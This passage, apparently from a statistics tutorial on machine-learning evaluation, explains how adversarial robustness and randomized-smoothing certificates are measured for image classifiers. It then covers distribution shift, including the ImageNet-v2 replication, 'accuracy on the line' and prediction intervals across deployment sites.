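| One in a million | 4.8s | 82 |
| One in a trillion | 7.0s | 55 |

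Even a model that fails on only one noisy copy in a trillion has a failure 55 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. With s = 0.1, the noise typically changes each colour value by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest failure changes each value by about 0.15 of a level on average. An ordinary image file would round away changes that small, so a practical attack would need somewhat larger changes, but they could still be invisible.

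Random trials with smaller noise are even less likely to find the failure. If the noise is ten times as long as the smallest successful perturbation, its component in the critical direction must reach 39 standard deviations to cause an error, which will never happen in practice. If the noise is a hundred times as long, the component must reach 3.9 standard deviations, which happens about once in 19,000 draws. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that noise of limited size changes the answer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the noise is much larger than the attack.

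*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations for simple classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the theory to nonlinear ones. The 2016 study also covers an intermediate case, in which an attacker picks the worst perturbation within a random subset of directions. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as one who controls them all. If the error rate in noise is 1%, this longer perturbation is still only about one-seventeenth the length of the noise.

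The formula does not give a minimum safe distance, because real boundaries are not flat. A thin region of misclassified images could reach almost to the original image yet take up so little space that random noise hardly ever lands in it.

### How real networks compare with a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD, an attack that moves the image towards a wrong answer in many small steps. For most images, the nearest error was roughly as far away as it would be with a flat boundary. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

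They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a model's error rate under Gaussian noise is u, and u is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s Φ⁻¹(u) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as this theorem allows, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues examined came close to that limit. They concluded that adversarial inputs need no special explanation, since networks that make errors in noise must also have errors near most noisy images. (The theorem is about noisy copies, so it doesn't settle how close the nearest error is to the clean image.)

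Predictions of the distance from a clean image to its nearest error can be far off. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at a noise level of 0.08, which suggests an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024. The errors found in noise may therefore belong to a different class from the nearest error. They also report an exception among networks that read handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved resistance to small perturbations without improving accuracy in noise.

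If robustness to noise and robustness to attack are closely linked, training for either should improve both. In these experiments, training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack, and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur. But adversarial training also reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, which an evaluator who tested only noise and small attacks would have missed.

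Later results show that accuracy in noise and adversarial robustness do not always go together. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tested a training method that made a network more accurate in strong noise but easier to attack. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet18 that did well in Gaussian noise but had no adversarial robustness. A low error rate in noise is therefore poor evidence that no adversarial inputs lie nearby, although frequent errors are good evidence that some do.

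Ford and colleagues also found that results on artificially noisy images can depend heavily on the file format. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of images correctly when the researchers added the strongest Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% on the public ImageNet-C files with the same type and level of noise. Those files are JPEGs, and compression had altered the noise in a way that people can barely see.

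### What a score under attack measures

Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness by running an attack on each test image and counting how often the model is still right. Suppose the company does this with 1,000 images, and its detector withstands the attack on 600 of them. The Wald interval for the accuracy under attack runs from 57.0% to 63.0%.

The interval accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of attack. If the company ran the same attack on another 1,000 images from the same source, it would probably get a similar score. But suppose the detector is right on only 450 of the original images under a better attack, with an interval of 41.9% to 48.1%. The two intervals do not overlap, but both can be correct because they estimate accuracy under different attacks.

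Adversarial robustness requires the model to withstand every allowed perturbation, so a model's robustness can't exceed its accuracy under any one attack. This makes 63.0% a valid upper limit for adversarial robustness in the first test, with about 97.5% confidence. The lower end of the interval, 57.0%, is not a lower limit, and testing more images wouldn't make it one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust when first published.

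A defence can also raise the score without making the model more secure. Many attacks use the model's gradient to find the change to an image that increases the error fastest. Some defences only make the gradient useless, so the attack fails even though the model still misclassifies images close to the original. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences with this flaw, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Their noise test is an easy check on a defence that claims a large gain, although passing it would be little evidence that the defence works.

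Attacks often begin from a random starting point, and the score then depends on how many starts the evaluator allows. Suppose that no start succeeds on 50% of the images, every start succeeds on 20%, and one start in five succeeds on the remaining 30%. With one start per image, the model's expected accuracy is 74%. With ten starts, counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds, it falls to

50% + 30% × 0.8¹⁰ = 53%.

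With fifty starts, accuracy is almost exactly 50%. Averaging the scores from ten separate runs would be a mistake, because the average would stay near 74% while a persistent attacker would bring accuracy down to 53%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of starts and whether they kept the worst result for each image when they publish a score.

Some defences resize each image by a random amount before classifying it, so the same adversarial input can fail once and succeed the next time. If the model classifies a given adversarial input correctly on 90% of attempts, a test with one attempt per image will usually record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who is allowed twenty attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. The evaluator's attack must also average over the defence's random choices. Otherwise the attack is tuned to one random choice that will not recur, and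 the model's score is too high.

### Randomized smoothing

Attacks can give only an upper limit on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation shorter than a certain length changes the model's answer. Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for any classifier, but it changes how the classifier makes predictions. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common class. Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for this method.

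Let p₁ be the probability that the original classifier chooses its most frequent class for a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = (s/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the radius simplifies to s Φ⁻¹(p₁). The proof for this case has four steps:

1. A perturbation of length δ moves the centre of the noise by δ.
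2. Among all classifiers that choose the top class with probability p₁ before the move, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
3. That boundary lies at a distance of s Φ⁻¹(p₁) from the original image, so the probability of the top class after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − δ/s).
4. This probability stays above one half as long as δ is less than s Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The radius equals the boundary distance calculated earlier, with u = 1 − p₁. That distance is correct for an ordinary classifier only if its boundary is flat. A flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier, so its boundary is guaranteed to be at least that far away. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of the classifier.

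Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how often the classifier chooses that class.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p₁ at an error level of 0.001.
4. If the limit exceeds one half, return the class and the radius s Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

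Step 2 needs new copies because using the same copies to choose the class and measure its share would bias the share upwards. The same bias arises when a company picks the best of forty detectors on one test set. If the classifier chooses the class for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies and s is 0.5, the lower limit is 98.9% and the certified radius is about 1.1.

Here the i.i.d. assumption holds because the evaluator draws the noise from a random number generator. The Clopper-Pearson limit is therefore valid for any classifier and image. The probability of a false certificate for any given image is at most 0.1%.

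Everyday predictions need fewer draws. The smoothed classifier can compare the two most frequent classes with a coin-toss test and abstain if the lead could be due to chance. With 100 draws split between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67. On ImageNet with s = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by altering images so that the top two classes are nearly tied, so a car that relied on this method would need a safe way to respond when the classifier abstains.

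The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. A perturbation of length 1 can change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

| Noise s | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
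| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. Each certificate took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images. If they drew these at random, the 95% interval for the 49% figure runs from 44.6% to 53.4%. The guarantee for each image does not reduce this sampling error, and the figure describes the target population only if the images are independent draws from it.

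### How the number of draws limits the radius

Even if the classifier gives the same answer for every noisy copy, a finite sample can't show that p₁ is exactly 1. After n unanimous draws at an error level of α, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is α^(1/n), because a smaller p₁ would produce n out of n with a probability below α. The largest radius that anyone can certify in this way is therefore

R_max = s Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

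For α = 0.001 and s = 0.5, this gives:

| Unanimous draws | Lower limit for p₁ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws takes ten times as much computation and adds only 0.31 to the radius. This limit on the radius comes entirely from the sampling and would apply even to a classifier that gave the same answer for every image. It explains why published curves of certified accuracy suddenly drop to zero at a certain radius.

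### Refinements since 2024

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that 100,000 draws are often unnecessary. Researchers usually want to know only whether an image is robust at one preset radius, and a few hundred draws may be enough for that. But an evaluator can't compute the usual limit after every draw and stop when the result is favourable, because each check adds a chance of error and the total risk can rise well above 0.1%.

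Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every draw. The probability is at least 99.9% that every interval contains the true p₁, so the evaluator may stop at any time. One version updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, and allows an error probability of α/[k(k + 1)] at the kth update. Since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, the total error probability never exceeds α.

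Another version treats the draws as a betting game. For each possible value of p₁, it sets odds that would be fair if that value were true, and it discards the value once a bettor would have multiplied the original stake by 1,000. The probability of discarding the true value this way is at most one in 1,000, however many draws are made. On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 draws to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

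Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is conservative because counts are whole numbers. With 100 draws, the lower limit never exceeds 93.3%, so its coverage is 100% instead of 99.9% for any true p₁ above that figure. Including a random number W between 0 and 1 in the calculation makes the coverage exact. After n unanimous draws, the limit becomes (α/W)^(1/n). The gain is usually small. With 100,000 draws and W = 0.5, the largest radius in the example rises from 1.91 to 1.92. If W is below 0.001, the limit is 100% and the radius is infinite. This happens with probability 0.001, which is exactly the permitted error probability.

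Most certificates use 1 − p₁ as an upper limit for p₂, so they fail whenever p₁ is below one half. Estimating p₂ separately can help. If p₁ is 40%, p₂ is 20% and s is 0.5, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.15. But the evaluator must then control the error across every class that might be the runner-up, and ImageNet has 999 of these. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses a first sample to merge the unlikely classes, which typically leaves only three to five groups to correct for. It argues that earlier work, including Voráček's, divided the error level incorrectly when p₂ was estimated separately. The objection does not affect certificates that use 1 − p₁.

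Delattre and colleagues also calculate larger radii by accounting for how quickly the classifier's output can change as the image changes. They call these radii approximations because they can only estimate the maximum rate of change near an image. For one network, the estimate was 25, while the upper bound they could calculate was about three trillion. The larger radii aren't certificates, but they may help explain why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates imply.

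*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number of model runs much further by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a quick check and sets the check's strictness using a separate collection of images. The chance that the check approves an input whose answer an attacker has changed is guaranteed to be at most 5%, on average over future inputs. In an ImageNet test with a radius of 0.14, the check approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. It took 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000, including the runs needed to choose the class.

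This saving again requires the original images behind future inputs to be exchangeable with those used to set the check, which means that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but an attacker who chooses which image to start from could violate it. The 5% is also an average over all inputs, so if the check approves 56% of them, up to one in eleven approved answers could have been changed. These errors could all occur at night, because the guarantee doesn't apply separately to each kind of scene.

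### Certified answers can be wrong

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates do not yet make models secure. A certificate shows that nearby images get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already moved an image well into the wrong class, the smoothed classifier may certify the wrong answer. Even a useless classifier that gave every image the same class would receive a certificate for every image.

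This objection applies to certificates for new images in use, where nobody knows the right answer. It does not affect certified accuracy on a labelled test set, which counts only correct answers. Certificates still have some value in use, because if the attacker can't move an image farther than the certified radius, the model would give the same answer for the original image. Cullen and colleagues accept this but point out that real attackers need not stay within that limit.

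The way a certificate measures distance adds to the problem. If an attacker changes all 150,528 colour values equally, a radius of 1.9 allows a change of only 1.9/388 per value, or 1.25 brightness levels. Many tests allow every value to change by 8 levels, which is a distance of 12.2. Rotating or shifting the image slightly can produce a much greater distance, although a person would hardly notice the change. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see certificates learn where to search for failures, so developers should restrict access to them.

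They also worry that words like "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection. They consider the objection that partial security is better than none and accept that certificates can help, but expect the harm from false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They don't report measurements of how users respond, so this part of the argument is a prediction, though the mathematical limits do not depend on it.

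### Worst case or probability

Most research on robustness is about the worst case, as *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Some researchers think developers should aim instead for probabilistic robustness, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) contrasts with the worst-case view.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for probabilistic robustness, which means resisting most perturbations rather than all of them. It considers training against the worst case too conservative, because such training sacrifices accuracy on ordinary images to rule out perturbations that hardly ever occur. Finding the worst perturbation is also a hard optimisation problem, so the training may miss it. In the high-dimensional settings the work analyses, classifiers that resist most perturbations can be as accurate on clean images as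 the best possible classifier, but adversarially robust ones cannot. In PRBench, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by about 11 points.

Failure probability also has a statistical advantage over a worst-case score. An evaluator can estimate it from random draws and give it a valid interval, whereas attacks give only an upper limit on the worst-case score and certificates only a lower limit, and the two are often far apart. Goodfellow, who worked on early adversarial attacks, describes the usual contest over small perturbations as a research tool that is irrelevant to most practical purposes. Real attackers don't need to keep the change small and can use a sticker or an odd object. Developers may therefore be giving up accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody would carry out.

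The strongest argument for the worst-case standard is that an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. A failure that occurs in one noisy copy in a million is negligible when the noise comes from a camera, but an attacker needs to find it only once. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest failure is 82 times closer to the image than typical noise. Even without an attacker, a worst-case guarantee covers every noise distribution within the stated limit, including those the evaluator did not consider.

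The right standard therefore depends mainly on where the perturbations come from. For sensor noise in a car, a failure probability is the more useful target, because it relates directly to how often the car will miss a pedestrian. It is the wrong target for a face-recognition lock, where intruders choose the inputs and can repeat whatever works. A guarantee against small pixel changes is also not enough for the lock, since an intruder can wear a disguise. Its developers need to test the changes an intruder could make, using testers who are allowed to adapt their attacks to the finished system.

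## Distribution shift and what a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes only the distribution the test images came from. When a test score is used to predict accuracy in deployment, as in the daytime test example, its error is the sampling error plus a bias, D − A. This bias is the shift gap, the difference between a detector's accuracy on the test distribution and its accuracy in deployment. A larger test set does not reduce the gap, and none of the usual intervals includes it.

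Distribution shift can change accuracy by much more than the width of the confidence interval. If a classifier gets 75% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images right, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points and the 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either way. When researchers built a new test set by the same procedure, classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

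Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran this experiment to find out whether years of tuning on the same images had inflated the scores. They followed the original procedure closely:

1. They collected candidate photographs for each of the 1,000 classes from Flickr, the original source, using only uploads from a similar period.
2. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who picked out the images that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency.
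3. They mixed original validation images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too.
4. For each class, they drew ten candidates whose selection frequencies matched the distribution for the original images, and they removed wrong labels by hand.

The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNet-v2. Their average selection frequency was 73%, compared with 71% for the original images, which suggests they were slightly easier to recognise. But the model that scored highest on the original images fell from 82.9% accuracy to 72.2% on the new ones, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. By one common measure, the best model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

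The drop could be due to chance, a difference between the two distributions, or overfitting to the original images. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since even a 99.99% confidence interval for 10,000 images extends at most two percentage points either way.

### Overfitting through test-set reuse

Developers had compared models on the original validation images for almost a decade, so the models were not independent of the test set. But choosing the models with the best scores could not by itself have caused such a large drop. If a developer tried 1,000 equally good, independent models and kept the best score on 50,000 images, that score would be only about 0.6 percentage points too high. Developers who use each score to design the next model could overfit more.

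If they had, the newest models should lose the most on fresh images, because they have the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues found no such pattern. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old images went with slightly more than a point on the new ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, where the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69. The best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

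The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is partly a result of measuring in percentages, because the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when a model makes few errors. Converting each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability a, corrects for this. On this scale, both CIFAR-10 models drop by 0.45. On ImageNet, AlexNet drops by 0.31 and the best model by 0.36. The new images therefore seem to be harder by a similar amount for every model, old or new, which would be unexpected if overfitting had grown over the years.

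Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why heavy reuse of the test set did little harm. Researchers may respond only to clear improvements, which reveal little about individual test images. Models trained in similar ways on the same images may also be too alike for developers to find one that does well on the test set by luck. But the experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new data by about the same amount.

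Reusing data to select models is more dangerous when the data are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to correct models that rely on misleading cues, and chose the settings by accuracy on validation images. The chosen models did considerably worse on the test images, and in one face dataset the wrong setting scored higher on the validation images. The study warns that when a rare group has only two validation images, a long search can find a model that gets both right by chance. A model that is right on half of such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. If twenty such models made their errors independently, at least one would almost certainly do so.

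### A bias in the matching

Because overfitting was unlikely, Recht and colleagues looked at how they had selected the images. They drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates, all with checked labels, and compared the average accuracy on each with that on the original images.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
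| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected per class | 93% | +2.1 |

The choice of images alone changes average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks released after AlexNet. If accuracy depends this strongly on selection frequency, a small error in matching that frequency could cause a large drop.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found such an error. They explain it with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. These fair coins will have the same results as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

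Selection frequencies based on ten workers are noisy in the same way. Most Flickr candidates are less clear than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a similar screening. If eight of ten workers select a Flickr image, that frequency is therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same frequency for an ImageNet image. Matching the two images by frequency then pairs the ImageNet image with a Flickr image that is probably less clear, even though each measurement is right on average.

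Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. They assume that the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b among the Flickr candidates, and one with parameters a + 1 and b in ImageNet. If n workers rate each image, the matched set is a mixture of the two distributions, and the share that still looks like unfiltered Flickr is

(a + b) / (n + a + b).

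With a = b = 2, this share is 29% for ten workers per image and 9% for forty. Researchers can reduce it only by using more workers per image, not by collecting more images.

To measure the actual bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both test sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. ImageNet-v2 had earlier appeared to be two points higher than the original set, but it was now 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid workers more and admitted only those with good records. The workers could not tell which test set an image came from, so these changes should not have favoured either set.

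The original data were also consistent with noise in the ratings causing the drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the ratings noisier, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original images. The average drop before any correction was 11.7 ± 1.0 points. They tried three methods:

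1. Weighting the new images to match the frequencies measured by the 40 workers left a drop of 5.7 points. This is still too large, because 40 ratings are also noisy.
2. The jackknife, which leaves out one worker at a time to estimate how the bias depends on the number of workers, reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
3. A model of the true selection frequencies, which treats the workers' choices as random draws around them, reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

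The last estimate depends on the form of the model, but changing the number of parameters made little difference. Part of the remaining drop may come from a bias that none of the methods corrects. The original images passed two screenings, one in the original project and one in the replication, while the new images passed only the second. Some workers also select images more readily than others, and the model does not account for this. Overfitting and real differences between the photographs could explain the rest.

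The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. The slope between old and new accuracy falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones. There is still no sign that overfitting has grown, since newer models don't clearly lose more.

Shankar and Schmidt, who worked on the replication, later published evidence relevant to the dispute with Miller, Taori and colleagues in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They tested ImageNet models that had no training on CIFAR-10 on the original CIFAR-10 test set and a rebuilt one. Accuracy was lower on the rebuilt set, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that the usual drop comes partly from training on the original distribution and partly from harder images. They add that people do about equally well on both sets, so the new images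 seem to be harder only for the models. These CIFAR-10 results do not directly test Engstrom and colleagues' correction, which concerns ImageNet.

For someone forecasting accuracy, the dispute is more about what caused the shift gap than whether it exists, since the models did get fewer of the new images right. Even if careful matching had left a gap of only 2.1 points, the lower end of the corrected estimate, it would be more than five times the 0.4 points that the confidence interval allows.

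### Accuracy on the line

The ranking of models was also stable under many other shifts. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original one, after applying Φ⁻¹ to both. The points often lay close to a straight line, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. The table shows how much of the variation in shifted accuracy the line explains.

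| Original images | Shifted images | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 88.1% |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 44% |

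Training a model longer, adding more images of the original kind or changing its settings usually moved it along the line. Recht and colleagues tried adversarial training in one case, on the rebuilt CIFAR-10, and it did not lift models above the line.

Recht and colleagues show how a line could arise. Suppose that image difficulty t follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a model with skill s is right on an image with probability Φ(s − t). This is the probability that s − t + Z is above zero, where Z is a standard normal variable. Since s − t + Z has mean s − μ and variance σ² + 1, the model's accuracy is

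a = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

For any test set, Φ⁻¹(a) is therefore a linear function of skill, so plotting each model's value on one test set against its value on another gives a straight line. If only the average difficulty changes, every model drops by the same amount on this scale. A drop of 0.35 lowers one model's accuracy from 75% to 63%, but another's from 95% to 90%.

The line can help a company choose between two detectors, but it doesn't give the accuracy of either in a new city. Its slope and height differ from one shift to the next, and fitting it requires labelled images from the new city, which the company could use to measure the detectors directly.

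### When the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues' clearest exception is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. One possible reason is that images from the same slide or hospital are very similar, which reduces the effective sample size. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, making the test images more alike increased the variation in accuracy under shift.

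A second theoretical model, by Miller and colleagues, suggests when to expect a line. Suppose that the images of two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on m and −m, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with direction w, a vector of length 1, has accuracy Φ(w·m/σ). Now let the shift multiply m by α, add a step of length β in a direction v, and multiply σ by γ. The new accuracy a′ satisfies

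Φ⁻¹(a′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(a) + β(w·v)/(γσ).

The first term gives a straight line. If v is a random direction, w·v is typically about 1/√d in size, so the second term is close to zero in high dimensions. But if someone who knows the classifier chooses v, w·v can be −1. With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and d = 100,000, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% after a random shift but to 74% after the worst one. Each classifier has its own worst direction, so a shift aimed at one model can also change how the models rank.

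Random noise can weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and shifted images if its correlations between pixels differ from those in the images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pixel correlations as real CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit explained 93% of the variation instead of 44%.

A more recent objection is that a close linear fit between original and shifted accuracy can hide groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. A model might learn to recognise a disease from a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays. The model would then be more accurate at that hospital, but could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the mark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with an algorithm that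 selects the shifted images on which accuracy is most negatively correlated with original accuracy.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. For wildlife camera images, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 of the 6,122 images. Both results can hold because the images outside the subset can dominate the overall trend. Suppose a model that is more accurate on the original collections scores 2 points lower on 77% of the new images but 25 points higher on the other 23%. It still scores about 4 points higher overall.

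An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to select it. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation. The selected subsets also had some recognisable features, such as partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures in the wildlife images, and a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining in the chest X-rays. But the check used new models on the same images, so testing new infrared pictures would give better evidence that the pattern extends beyond the images the algorithm picked.

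The subsets also varied in size, from about three-quarters of the chest X-rays to 6% of the images in PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for "6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages correspond to subsets with a correlation below −0.3, which is only a weak tendency for better models to do worse and doesn't show that the best model was the worst on the whole subset.

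Other work helps explain when the line should fail. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple classifier that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause large errors under shift, and finds that the correlation can become negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks show a line because they leave out the shifts under which models that rely on shortcuts would do badly. If so, a developer can't take the line on those benchmarks as evidence that a more accurate detector will also be better on the road.

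### Current vision and vision-language models

Huge collections of web images may include examples of a shift, so models trained on them can lie above the line for models trained only on the original images. This also makes these models hard to test. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks resemble one another closely, and that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, does well on them without further training. CLIP's training data may include similar images, or even the same ones. A small drop on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new conditions.

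Large drops still occur on other test sets. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 86.7% on familiar kinds of images but 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of unusual ones. The published precision and recall imply that guessing would score 50%. Each set has about 6,000 items, so the confidence interval for the 86.7% score extends only 0.9 points either way. Newer models may do better on unusual images, but a narrow interval for familiar images would not be evidence that they do.

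Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also react differently to a shift. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and measured how well their intermediate reasoning matched the images. Among pairs whose accuracy differed by no more than one point, the model with the better match lost 4–7% less under shift. The study reports a correlation of 0.83 between this measure and performance under shift, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.91. That interval looks too narrow. The standard formula gives 0.64 to 0.92 for 24 independent results, and these are not independent because each model contributes three.

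A model's own confidence doesn't reliably make up for what a confidence interval leaves out. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new scanners and regions. Models built on large pre-trained networks gave more trustworthy confidence values than models trained from scratch. But methods that made confidence more accurate under shift often made it less accurate on images like the original ones.

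### Sites as the sampled unit

A company that has tested its detector in several cities can use the differences in accuracy between them to estimate how much accuracy might change in another city. Suppose the accuracies in five cities are 94%, 91%, 88%, 93% and 84%, each from 1,000 independent images, for a mean of 90%. Treating all 5,000 images as one sample gives an interval of 90 ± 0.8 points, which applies only to future images from these five cities in equal proportions.

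To estimate the average over all cities like these, the company must treat the city as the sampled unit. The standard deviation s of the five accuracies is 4.1 points. Using the t distribution, as for drives, the interval for the mean is

90 ± 2.78 × 4.1/√5 = 90 ± 5 points.

This interval still does not describe the next city. A prediction interval does, because it is a range that should contain the accuracy at one new site in 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure. Let τ be the standard deviation of accuracy between cities and k the number of cities tested. The new city's accuracy has variance τ² around the true mean, and the observed mean has variance τ²/k. If the cities are independent draws, the difference between the two has variance τ²(1 + 1/k), so the prediction interval is

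mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

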